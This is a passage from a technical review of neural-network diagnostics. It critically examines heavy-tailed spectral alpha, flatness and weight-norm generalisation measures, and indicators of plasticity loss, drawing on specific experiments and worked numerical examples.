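| 5 | 4.2 | −1.7 | 96% | −87.0 |
| 6 | 3.8 | −7.0 | 91% | −86.8 |

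Restoring the starting weights of layers 3, 4 or 5 did little damage, but it often pushed their alphas far above 6. Giving layers new random weights reduced accuracy to chance, yet some of those layers had alphas around 5. Across the experiment, the average Spearman correlation between alpha and accuracy was −0.05. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that alpha and similar metrics are unrelated to performance or training.

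This goes too far, partly because the resets preserve the network's behaviour only approximately. Even in layer 4, the most robust, restoring the starting weights raises the error rate from 3.2% to 4.6%, an increase of more than 40%. In layers 2 and 6 it roughly triples the error rate.

A reset layer is untrained, so if its alpha rises from 4 to 15, the theory's classification of it as "undertrained" is correct, even though the network still works. The experiment is evidence against using one layer's alpha to judge the whole network, but it doesn't refute the claim that alpha shows whether that layer has learned anything.

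The comparison between the two kinds of reset is also an unfair test of alpha. The starting weights and the new random weights come from the same distribution, so no statistic of a single layer's eigenvalues could reliably distinguish them. The starting weights work better because the other layers developed alongside them during training. Any metric computed on each layer separately has this limitation, but one that compared neighbouring layers might avoid it.

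### Larger networks

Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the test on four larger public models. They replaced one layer at a time with new random weights, ten times per layer, and measured alpha and accuracy after each replacement.

| Model | Parameters | Average alpha before resets | Accuracy before resets | Spearman correlation after resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (images) | 21.8 million | 3.4 | 73.3% | 0.01 |
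| ViT (images) | 86.6 million | 4.3 | 79.1% | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 (text) | 127 million | 3.9 | 39.1% | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 Large (text) | 774 million | 4.0 | 43.9% | −0.13 |

ViT, a vision transformer, still averaged over 77% accuracy after random weights replaced the trained weights of one layer in an attention block. Only a few of these random layers had alphas in the good range, between 2 and 6. Replacing a layer of ResNet34 in the same way usually reduced accuracy much more. In its downsampling layers, which shrink the image representation, 43% of the random replacements had alphas in the good range, but average accuracy after these replacements was only 16%.

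The near-zero correlations are much weaker evidence than they seem, because they would probably appear even if alpha ranked normally trained networks perfectly. New random weights contain no information about how much the network relied on the old ones, and their alpha depends only on the layer's shape and on chance.

A fairer test would check whether a layer's alpha before the reset predicts how much accuracy the network loses. The MNIST results give little evidence that it does. Resetting layer 1 lowers accuracy by far the most, yet layer 1 has the highest alpha, which should mean it is the least well trained. The other five layers have similar alphas, but resetting them has very different effects on accuracy. These results cover only six layers of one small design, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

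Some measures passed the MNIST reset test. Mason-Williams and colleagues recorded how often units in a reset layer were active when their counterparts in the original network were not, or vice versa. The frequency of these mismatches had an average Spearman correlation of −0.78 with accuracy. But computing it requires test inputs and the original network, and anyone who also has the correct answers can measure the loss of accuracy directly.

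### Spotting an untrained layer

The same experiments suggest that alpha works fairly well for the more modest task of identifying layers that have learned nothing. Mason-Williams and colleagues generated 10,000 random versions of each of three kinds of layer. With standard starting weights, the average alpha was 11 for a layer of 512 by 512 weights (17% fell between 2 and 6), 13 for a ViT layer (8%) and 18 for a ResNet34 layer (6%). In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, every layer they reset had an alpha outside that range.

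An alarm for alphas above 6 would therefore catch most untrained layers of these kinds, though it would miss more than a third of the untrained downsampling layers in ResNet34. A simpler check might do just as well. For a large square layer of random weights with variance σ², almost all the eigenvalues in step 1 lie below 4σ². An engineer could look for eigenvalues well above that limit without fitting a power law. Researchers would have to compare the two methods to find out whether alpha adds anything.

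Few people download a network with a completely random layer, so success at this task wouldn't show that alpha can rank working networks.

### Starting weights and fixed alphas

In other experiments, Mason-Williams and colleagues avoided the problem of reset layers by training whole networks on MNIST from unusual starting weights. They varied the spread of the weights' eigenvalues to produce a wide range of initial alphas.

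Networks that started with an average alpha between 1 and 3 failed to learn and kept roughly the same alpha, so some of them were in the good range throughout training. Networks that started above 6 learned well, and their alphas fell during training, although some finished above 6. Networks with standard starting weights finished with alphas between 2 and 6.

Mason-Williams and colleagues infer that many trained networks fall in the good range partly because most people start training with similar random weights. They accept that the downward drift in alpha is consistent with the original theory's claim that training produces heavier tails, but they doubt that the resulting alpha indicates how well the network will perform.

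Next, they held alpha fixed. Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the stretch factors, and U and V determine the directions. They chose Σ so that every layer in a network had an alpha in the same range (2 to 6, 10 to 12, or 18 to 20), then trained only U and V. Networks in all three ranges reached similar accuracies, with an average of 90.2% for those with the highest alphas.

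Alpha made no meaningful difference in this design, which is evidence against a causal role. But these networks had an error rate of 9.8%, three times that of the ordinary networks. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to the fixed stretch factors, which restrict what the network can learn. A network can reach 90% accuracy on an easy task without a good alpha, but the experiment doesn't show whether gaining the next 6 or 7 points depends on letting the spectrum change.

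An experiment in their appendix is a better counterexample. They started with every stretch factor equal to 1 and trained U, Σ and V together. The networks reached 97.5% accuracy, slightly better than the ordinary ones, with an average alpha of 34. When they trained only Σ, alpha fell to 10, but accuracy was only 37%. A user who had only the weights and trusted alpha would have chosen the much worse network.

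A defender of the theory could reply that these spectra started out completely flat, and that alpha has no clear meaning for a layer without a heavy tail. That limit is reasonable, but it requires users to check the fit before they trust alpha.

Looking only at checkpoints from the successful networks would have given the opposite impression. Their alpha fell from 249 after the first pass through the training data to 34 at the end, while their accuracy rose from 90% to 97.5%, as the theory predicts.

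### Does a power law fit?

The power-law fit is hard to check. Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled the eigenvalues of their 100 ordinary MNIST networks and found that a log-normal curve fitted all six layers better than a power law. Pooling may have biased the result, since a mixture of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. A truncated power law, which falls off faster for the largest eigenvalues, also fitted better, but this is a weak objection to the power-law claim because Martin and colleagues already describe the tail as truncated.

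For the five large models, the tests were usually inconclusive, and the power law didn't clearly fit better than the log-normal in any layer. The log-normal fitted better in 10 of ResNet34's 37 layers. The tests were inconclusive for the other 27 and for all 145 layers of GPT-2 Large. Alpha could still be a useful summary of how heavy a tail is, but these results give little support to the physical interpretation.

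Small layers cause another problem. The last layer of each MNIST network has only ten eigenvalues. Across 100 networks, that layer's alpha averages 3.8 with a standard error of 0.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 8. At least one network's alpha must therefore be far above the good range, though a single extreme value could account for nearly all of the spread.

### Alpha as a tuning rule

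Engineers also use alpha to decide how to treat different layers of the same network. Mason-Williams and colleagues list methods that use it to choose how many weights to remove from each layer of a language model (pruning), to set the learning rate and weight decay for each layer, and to decide when to stop training. The reset experiments don't rule out these uses. A pruning method only needs alpha to rank the layers of one normally trained network, so it can work even if alpha is useless for comparing networks.

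But successful pruning wouldn't show that alpha measures the quality of training, because alpha varies with a layer's type and position. In the VGG networks, it rises from about 2 in the early convolutional layers to about 5 in the later ones, then drops to between 2 and 2.5 in the final fully connected layers. A rule that removes more weights from layers with high alphas would mostly prune the later convolutional layers, and a rule based on position alone might work just as well.

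To test whether alpha is useful beyond a layer's position and type, researchers could keep the same set of pruning rates but assign them by position, or shuffle the alphas among neighbouring layers of the same type. If accuracy after pruning were no worse, alpha would add nothing useful. The same controls would work for learning rates. Even if a method lowers alpha and improves accuracy, the lower alpha may not have caused the improvement.

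### Learning to predict accuracy from weights

Despite alpha's problems, weights do contain some information about accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes predictors that learn the relationship from examples instead of relying on a theory. The paper uses a collection of 120,000 small convolutional networks trained on four image datasets. The predictors estimated accuracy from simple statistics of the weights with an R² above 0.98. They could also rank networks trained on a dataset new to the predictors.

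This is much stronger evidence that weights carry information about accuracy than the results for alpha on a few dozen downloaded networks. But the predictors must be trained on many similar networks with known accuracies. That is practical for small image classifiers, which each take little compute to train, but not for large language models, where a user may have only a handful of comparable models.

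## Do flatness and weight-size measures predict performance on new data?

Networks with flatter minima or smaller weights often have smaller generalisation gaps, at least when researchers compare networks trained in similar ways. But changing the optimiser or learning rate can greatly alter many of these measures, or reverse their trends, while barely affecting test error. Some newer measures correlate strongly with the gap, but studies of them rarely check whether training settings, such as the strength of weight decay, predict it just as well.

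### Why flat minima should generalise

Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is how much the training loss rises after a small change to the weights. Researchers usually use the Hessian to measure it at a minimum, the low point where training settles. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the sum of the eigenvalues, called the trace, describes the overall curvature.

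Flatness is thought to help because new data differ slightly from the training data, so the test loss has its minimum in a slightly different place. If that minimum is 0.1 away in a direction with a curvature of 2, the extra loss is ½ × 2 × 0.1², or 0.01. With a curvature of 200, it is 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed the idea in *Flat Minima* (1997). Interest revived two decades later, when Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test error.

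PAC-Bayes theory gives the intuition a mathematical form. It replaces the trained network with a cloud of similar networks, for example by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, give a typical bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√m / δ)) / 2m)

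Both errors are averages over the cloud, and m is the number of training examples. KL measures how far the cloud is from a distribution that the researcher chose before training. If that distribution has the same noise as the cloud but is centred on zero, KL equals ‖w‖² / (2σ²), where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights.

Suppose the squared weights add up to 100, m is 50,000 and δ is 0.05. If σ is 0.1, the square root is 0.22, so test error could exceed training error by up to 22 percentage points. If the minimum is flat enough that σ can rise to 0.2 without adding training errors, this limit falls to 11 points. Small weights and a flat minimum therefore both improve the guarantee.

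The path norm is another measure of weight size. A path runs from an input to an output through one unit in each layer. Multiplying the squared weights along each path, adding up the products and taking the square root gives the path norm. If a network has two paths, one with weights 1 and 2 and the other with weights 3 and 1, its path norm is √(4 + 9), or about 3.6. The calculation closely resembles Synflow's, which uses absolute values instead of squares.

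### The same function with a different sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) applied the layer rescaling described earlier to flatness and showed that it can make a ReLU network's minimum arbitrarily sharp. The smallest such network has one input, one hidden ReLU unit and one output. Suppose the only training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 2, and the loss is the squared error. The table shows this network before and after a tenfold rescaling.

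| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 1 | 10 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight | 0.01 | 1 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 10 | 200.08 |
| L2 norm | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| Path norm | 2 | 2 |
| Loss after raising the outgoing weight by 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The trace is 20 times larger, although the two networks give the same output for every input. Ordinary sharpness therefore can't be what makes a network generalise. This rescaling doesn't affect the measures in the last two rows, which use the path norm or disturb each weight in proportion to its size, but that alone doesn't make them good predictors.

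Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, reply that the argument fails when training includes weight decay. The rescaled network has the same loss but a much larger penalty, because its squared weights add up to 100 instead of 5. Among pairs of weights whose product is 2, the pair with both weights at about 1.4 has the smallest penalty and also the lowest trace, 8. The penalty would therefore push training towards the flattest version of the function. This is a good answer for networks trained with weight decay, although it doesn't show that the trace predicts their generalisation gaps.

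Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that a training run can produce the same effect as deliberate rescaling. They study networks whose normalisation layers cancel any change in the overall size of the weights. For these networks, they prove that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay is equivalent to a second run with an exponentially growing learning rate. Both runs produce the same function at every step, but the weights in the second run keep growing. At 0.05% per step, they would be about 150 times larger after 10,000 steps.

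When Zhang and Louis trained on MNIST with an exponentially growing learning rate, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed near 10%. The path norm fails here because the weights grow in every layer, so no layer shrinks to offset the growth in the others. Few people train this way, so results from ordinary training matter more.

### Two large comparisons

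The best-known test is *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, who trained over 10,000 networks and computed more than 40 measures for them. To score a measure, they varied one training setting at a time, such as the learning rate, and calculated Kendall's tau between the measure and the generalisation gap. They averaged the results over the settings. This "granulated" score prevents one influential setting, such as depth, from creating the whole correlation.

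Two of the measures combined sharpness with the L2 norm, as PAC-Bayes theory suggests. Cheng and colleagues report taus of 0.360 and 0.398 for these measures. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.398 means the measure orders about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the norm made little difference to the correlation, so the norm seems to have added little information beyond sharpness.

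An average tau can hide settings for which a measure is always wrong. Suppose a measure always moves in the right direction when any of five settings changes, but always in the wrong direction when either of two others does. Its average tau is (5 − 2) / 7, or 0.43, which is higher than that of either combined measure, even though it would always mispredict the effect of changing either of those two settings.

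*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested how often each measure moved in the same direction as the gap between training and test performance when the settings changed. It scored each measure on the kind of change where that measure did worst, rather than on its average across all changes. By this standard, no measure predicted the direction of the gap's change better than chance.

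Under this strict standard, a measure can fail because of one bad comparison even if it works everywhere else. The standard suits the claim that a measure explains generalisation, because an explanation should hold whichever setting is changed. An engineer who tunes only the batch size could still use a measure that is reliable when batch size changes.

### Changing the optimiser or the learning rate

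Zhang and Louis tested robustness differently, by looking for changes in training that alter a measure but hardly affect test error. In their main example, they trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset. They used two common optimisers, both SGD with momentum and Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They divided the sum in the path norm by the number of training examples before taking the square root.

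With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was around 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was roughly 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at 0.001, it was between 100,000 and 1,000,000 for small training sets and fell about ten-thousandfold as the training set grew. Test error was similar in all three cases.

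The path norm's response to wrong labels was no more consistent. Zhang and Louis mislabeled a growing share of 10,000 training pictures, which makes test error rise. With SGD, the path norm fell as the share of wrong labels increased at a learning rate of 0.001, but rose when the learning rate was a hundred times higher. With Adam, a tenfold change in the learning rate was enough to reverse the trend.

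In another experiment, they shuffled the pixels of MNIST digits differently for the training and test sets, so a simple network did no better than guessing on the test set. Its path norm ranged from 0.1 to 6.6, depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule. The lower values were below those of some networks with an error rate of only about 3%.

Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure might respond to the choice of optimiser, since different optimisers can find different functions. But they argue that it should not change greatly when test error and predictions stay essentially the same. Two networks with equal test error may still compute different functions, because they may get different examples wrong. But a measure meant to predict test error should ignore differences that don't affect the error.

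Zhang and Louis also measured instability by comparing pairs of networks that had the same design and dataset and test errors within 1 percentage point of each other. They calculated the typical ratio between the two networks' values of each measure. Across six combinations of design and dataset, the ratio was about 2.9 for the path norm, 2.4 for the L2 norm and 1.7 for a leading PAC-Bayes measure. It was only 1.09 for a PAC-Bayes variant that scales its noise to the size of each weight.

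These ratios are a poor way to compare measures. The square root of the path norm would rank networks in the same order, but its ratio would be 1.7 instead of 2.9. A measure that varies a lot between good and bad networks can also tolerate more noise than one that hardly varies. Parameter count has a perfect ratio of 1 only because networks with the same design have the same number of parameters. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient. Their evidence that trends reverse is stronger, because changing a measure's scale cannot undo a reversal.

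### Easy and hard datasets

The leading PAC-Bayes measure has a different weakness. Its formula is

√(‖w‖² / 4σ² + ln(n / δ) + 10) / √n

where n is the number of training examples and σ is the amount of noise the trained weights can tolerate. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same settings. Test error was lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it also fell fastest on MNIST as the training set grew. The PAC-Bayes measure was nearly identical for all three datasets. It did fall as the training set grew, but the formula divides by √n, so some of that decline is automatic.

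The quality of the data affected the measure somewhat, but the choice of optimiser affected it much more. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.01, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels. With SGD at the same learning rate, it stayed between 12 and 13 however many labels were wrong.

This matters less to someone comparing networks trained on the same data, who already knows which dataset they used, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the measure explains why networks generalise, because task difficulty is one of the main things that determine test error.

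As an alternative, Zhang and Louis recommend a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. This bound correctly ranks two-class versions of the three datasets. But it depends only on the network's design and the training data, so all networks of the same design that fit the same data get the same value. It therefore can't distinguish a good training run from a bad one, which is what people mainly want an internal metric to do.

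### Counting the curved directions

Shoham and colleagues argue that researchers have been measuring flatness in the wrong way. In place of the trace, they propose a "soft rank":

soft rank = Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ)

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and λ is the coefficient that sets the strength of weight decay. A direction with a curvature far above λ counts as almost 1, and one far below λ as almost 0. If the curvatures are 100, 1 and 0.01 and λ is 1, the soft rank is about 1.5. The trace is 101, nearly all of it from one direction.

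Under certain conditions, the soft rank divided by the number of training examples provably approximates the expected generalisation gap when there are many examples. One condition is that the network is calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match how often it is right.

In experiments by Shoham and colleagues, the soft rank had a Kendall's tau of 0.84 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. The networks were far smaller than most used in practice. The simplest design had about 4,200 parameters, and the inputs were images shrunk to 7 by 7 grey pixels. The researchers trained all the networks with Adam, so the results don't show whether the soft rank would correlate as strongly with the gap under a different optimiser.

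The comparison also leaves out an obvious baseline, the weight decay coefficient λ itself. The experiments varied λ over a ten-million-fold range, and a larger λ directly lowers the soft rank and also tends to shrink the gap. At the top of the range, the penalty probably kept the weights near zero, so those networks would have learned almost nothing and had both a soft rank and a gap close to zero. Mixing these failed networks with working ones would inflate the correlation.

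All six measures in the comparison that include λ had a tau of at least 0.68, while the two without it did poorly. There is a good theoretical reason to include λ, so this pattern doesn't refute the theory. But we can't tell how much the Hessian contributes until someone reports the correlation for λ alone, or for networks that share the same λ.

Testing on held-out data is another simple baseline. If a network's true error rate is 10%, a test on 1,000 new examples estimates that rate with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The soft rank needs no held-out data, which is an advantage when data are scarce, but an engineer who can spare 1,000 examples may have little use for it.

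### Combining sharpness with size

Cheng and colleagues tested whether sharpness and size predict the gap better together than separately. Of the sixteen pairs of measures they tried, the most reliable combined a "function norm" with sharpness under large disturbances. The function norm is the overall size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's average score. One such sharpness measure is the average rise in loss after adding random noise to each weight, where the noise has a standard deviation of half the weight's size.

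The table shows how much of the variance in the generalisation gap this sharpness measure and the function norm explain in a linear regression (R²). BN and LN are two kinds of normalisation layer.

| Networks | Number | Sharpness alone | Function norm alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| VGG13 | 34 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| ResNet18 without BN | 58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
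| VGG13 without BN | 30 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| WideResNet | 24 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| ViT | 47 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WideResNet without BN | 47 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| ViT without LN | 28 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

In the first five rows, the two measures together clearly fit better than either alone. The regressions were not tested on new networks, but two predictors couldn't produce gains this large by chance in groups of this size. In the last three rows, adding sharpness to the function norm improves the fit only a little. For WideResNet without BN, none of the sixteen pairs did well.

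Cheng and colleagues rely more on the contradiction rate. For all pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and a lower function norm, this is the percentage in which that network has the larger gap. For VGG13, the rate is 2.8%, compared with 21.2% for sharpness alone and 24.1% for the function norm alone.

This comparison favors the combination, because each single measure has to order every pair of networks, while the combination skips pairs on which the measures disagree. The three percentages imply that it covers only about 58% of the VGG13 pairs. Two measures that each ordered 80% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would also be wrong on only 6% of the pairs on which they agreed. The R² values are a fairer comparison, since the regression makes a prediction for every network.

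The function norm also predicted performance on new data better than the other size measures when Cheng and colleagues pooled results across different designs, optimisers and datasets. But it uses only the network's outputs, so it is closer to a behavioural measure than an internal one.

The function norm may also correlate with the gap because it measures overconfidence, and the results don't show whether it predicts accuracy. Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss, and they kept only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less, so the gap is almost the same as the test loss. Doubling all of a network's output scores doubles the function norm without changing any answers, but it raises the loss on the examples the network gets wrong. In a two-class problem, if the wrong class leads by 2, doubling the scores raises the loss on that example from 2.1 to 4.0.

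### Sharpness when training never settles

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* that when the learning rate is large, the weights often keep moving around a region instead of settling at a single point, so the sharpness at any one point may be misleading. Their "sharpness dimension" estimates how many dimensions that region has.

In basic gradient descent, one step with learning rate η multiplies a small disturbance by |1 − ηh| in a direction with curvature h. The logarithm of this factor is positive if the disturbance grows and negative if it shrinks. To get the sharpness dimension, these logarithms are averaged over batches of data, then added from largest to smallest until the next one would make the total negative. The dimension is the number of logarithms added, plus their total divided by the size of the next one. If the averages are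 0.5, −0.2 and −0.6, the first two add up to 0.3 and the third would make the total negative, so the dimension is 2 + 0.3 / 0.6, or 2.5.

Tuci and colleagues tested the measure on small MNIST networks and on GPT-2, which they trained from scratch with three optimisers. With AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, ordinary sharpness correlated strongly and negatively with the gap in loss, the opposite of what the flat-minimum theory predicts. Versions of the sharpness dimension correlated positively with the gap most consistently across the three optimisers.

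Most of the competing measures in these tests were also geometric. The tests did not compare the sharpness dimension with learning rate or batch size, although the experiments varied both and its formula includes the learning rate. On a five-layer MNIST network, the sharpness dimension had the highest Kendall's tau over the whole grid of settings. When Tuci and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size separately, it did about as well as several older measures, and one of them scored slightly higher. Because its advantage appeared only when both settings varied together, it could come partly from the learning rate in the formula. Ranking the same networks by learning rate and batch size alone would show how much the Hessian adds.

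## Do inactive units and shrinking rank explain why a network stops learning?

After long training on changing tasks, a network may learn the next task worse than the same network would from fresh random weights. Researchers call this loss of plasticity and have blamed it on inactive units, shrinking rank and growing weights. All three often accompany it, but for each one, researchers have found settings where the relationship reverses. An indicator may still be useful in a setting where researchers have already checked it. The best predictors so far use the gradient on the new task, which comes close to measuring plasticity directly.

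### Worse than starting again

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks, which is different from forgetting skills it already had. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained one network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two classes of ImageNet pictures apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear network. The pairs of classes came in random order, so the later tasks were no harder on average.

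Inactive units are the most obvious possible explanation. A ReLU unit is "dead" if it outputs zero for every input. No gradient passes through it, so its incoming weights stop changing. Many papers use a looser test, calling a unit dormant if its average activation is below, say, 1% of the average for its layer. The terms aren't standard. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses "dormant" for units that output a positive value on every input, which is almost the opposite.

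If feature rank, the rank of a layer's activations, is low, many units duplicate each other and give the network little to build on in the next task. Dohare and colleagues use a smoothed version:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is one stretch factor of the matrix of activations divided by the sum of all of them. Four equal stretch factors give an effective rank of 4, while 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2. Weight rank applies the same idea to a layer's weights. A low value means that the layer passes on only a few directions of its input.

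The fourth indicator is the weight norm. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists several ways large weights could do harm, such as sharpening the loss landscape or pushing units into a range where they barely respond to their inputs.

Dohare and colleagues tracked three of these indicators over 800 versions of MNIST, each with its pixels shuffled differently. As accuracy declined, the average size of the weights grew, effective rank fell and up to 25% of the units became inactive. But the number of tasks completed might have predicted accuracy just as well. Accuracy rose over the first few tasks even though the weights were already growing.

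In their tests of remedies, a penalty on large weights eased the loss of plasticity, as the weight-norm explanation predicts. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, stopped the fall in effective rank after about 200 tasks but made the loss of plasticity worse.

### Fitting random targets

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, designed an experiment to refute such explanations, inspired by the robustness tests of Dziugaite and colleagues. They measured plasticity without using any of the indicators:

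1. Pause training and copy the network.
2. Give each input x the target a + sin(10⁵ f(x)), where f is a network with new random weights. The sine makes the targets nearly unpredictable. The constant a is the trained network's average prediction, which stops the test from favouring fresh networks, whose predictions start near zero.
3. Train the copy on these targets for 2,000 steps with its usual optimiser, and record the final loss.
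4. Repeat with ten random functions and average the losses.

Plasticity is a baseline, b, minus this average loss. For b they used the variance of the targets, which is the loss from always guessing their mean. If b is 0.5 and the average loss rises from 0.1 for the untrained network to 0.3 later in training, plasticity falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The size of the fall doesn't depend on b.

Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents and ran this test every 5,000 steps. Each agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns by trial and error to predict the future reward from each possible action. Its training targets depend partly on its own earlier predictions, so they keep changing even when the images and rewards don't. The agents saw images from either CIFAR-10 or MNIST and chose among ten actions. One task gave a reward for choosing the action that matched the image's label, another used random labels,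 and a third gave a reward for only one of the ten labels. The agents also differed in their optimisers and random seeds.

The researchers reasoned that a cause of plasticity loss should correlate with it in the same direction in every setting. All four indicators failed this test. The correlations for weight norm and weight rank changed sign between the two image datasets. For example, larger weights went with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 but slightly less on MNIST. The correlations for feature rank and inactive units changed sign between reward schemes. Most correlations were weak, and in many settings there was none.

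### What a change of sign rules out

The reversals are good evidence that none of these indicators explains plasticity loss everywhere. Lyle and colleagues go further and argue that a quantity whose correlation reverses "can be ruled out as a causal factor". This doesn't follow if plasticity loss has several causes.

Suppose each extra unit of weight norm adds 1 point of plasticity loss, and each extra percentage point of dead units adds 3. Suppose also that in some task, networks have half a percentage point fewer dead units for each extra unit of norm. Plasticity loss then changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points per unit of norm. The networks with the largest weights therefore lose the least plasticity in this task, even though larger weights increase plasticity loss when the share of dead units is fixed.

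Several of the same researchers later accepted this point in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024). They explain that a network whose units have all stopped responding receives no gradients, so its weights stop growing. The least plastic networks may therefore have only moderately large weights, even if weight growth contributed to their loss of plasticity.

The 2024 paper also suggests that the agents in the earlier experiment probably lost plasticity because they had to predict large numbers. An agent that expects a reward of 1 at every step, and discounts each further step by 1%, should predict a total of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Its targets therefore climb from near zero as it learns. To test this explanation without changing tasks, Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict random numbers plus a fixed constant. The larger the constant, the worse the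 networks later fitted new targets. If target size caused most of the loss in the 128 agents, that would help explain why the four indicators had weak and unstable correlations in that experiment, and the indicators might do better in other settings.

Chance could explain some of the reversals too. If half the agents saw each set of pictures, a true correlation of 0.1 would come out negative in a group of 64 about one time in five.

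An indicator that fails the sign test can still work as an alarm. Someone who always trains the same kind of agent on similar data can learn the sign of the correlation from past runs, but they can't assume it will be the same on a new task. Passing the test wouldn't prove causation, because a common cause such as training time could produce the same sign in every setting.

### Weight size and dead units together

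Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checked whether the indicators overlap in on-policy agents, which learn only from data that their current version has collected. The agents moved around small mazes, collecting blue jewels and avoiding red ones. The mazes, or the order of their pixels, changed over ten rounds. Juliani and Ash tried various remedies for plasticity loss and compared each agent's change in reward between the first and last rounds with five metrics.

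Juliani and Ash found that weight magnitude and the number of dead units each correlated with the change in reward. In a regression on all five metrics, weight and gradient magnitude predicted reward on the training mazes, but the number of dead units no longer did. They infer that weight magnitude explains the earlier correlation between dead units and reward. But on the test mazes, only the number of dead units remained predictive.

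The regression had few data points for its five predictors, because each point was the average result for one remedy under one kind of change. With so few points, a predictor can easily lose statistical significance when a related one enters the model. The choice of remedies may also have favoured weight magnitude as a predictor. Juliani and Ash left out two remedies because they directly affect weight magnitude or dead units, but kept several that shrink the weights or pull them back towards their starting values. Weight magnitude may therefore partly reflect which remedy an agent received. Juliani and Ash don't claim that large weights cause the loss of plasticity.

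### Curvature

After rejecting the four indicators, Lyle and colleagues proposed in 2023 that changes in the loss landscape drive plasticity loss. When they trained older checkpoints on random targets, the loss fell more slowly but didn't get stuck at a high level. They also found that gradient descent sharpened the landscape for new targets more than random steps of the same size. But they saw no obvious correlation between the Hessian's eigenvalues and scores among agents playing Atari games.

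*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) measured the Hessian's effective rank at the start of each new task. This rank is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves appreciably, and it fell along with plasticity in all the paper's benchmarks.

They also tested the older explanations on 1,280 MNIST images, reshuffling the labels for each task and varying only the activation function. Networks using tanh kept their plasticity even though their feature rank fell, while networks using leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, lost theirs. Adding a penalty that kept feature rank high didn't prevent the loss of plasticity. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed feature rank directly. A high feature rank is evidently not enough to preserve plasticity, although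 a very low one might still do harm.

Later work found that a network can stop learning even while its Hessian rank stays high. In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) describe a network trained with a penalty on large weights that kept a high Hessian rank while its accuracy on random-label MNIST fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. A second network, with a different penalty and a similarly stable rank, stayed at about 65%. They found comparable pairs for five other indicators, including sharpness and weight norm.

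Baveja and colleagues instead combine the noise in the gradient and the volatility of the sharpness to limit how far each layer's weights may move in one step. Keeping the steps below this limit improved accuracy across 40 tasks. But the resulting step sizes resembled the hand-designed schedules many engineers already use, which shrink the steps as training goes on. A comparison with one of those schedules would show whether the two signals are needed.

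### Predicting which checkpoints can learn

Papers still use the older indicators of plasticity. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures plasticity by the share of dormant units and the size of the gradient, and *FIRE* (2026) cites dormant units and falling effective rank as known signs of plasticity loss.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tested how well such indicators predict future learning. They saved checkpoints during long training runs, trained each one briefly on a new task, and recorded the percentage fall in its loss. The table shows how often each indicator correctly predicted which of two checkpoints would improve more in a single step.

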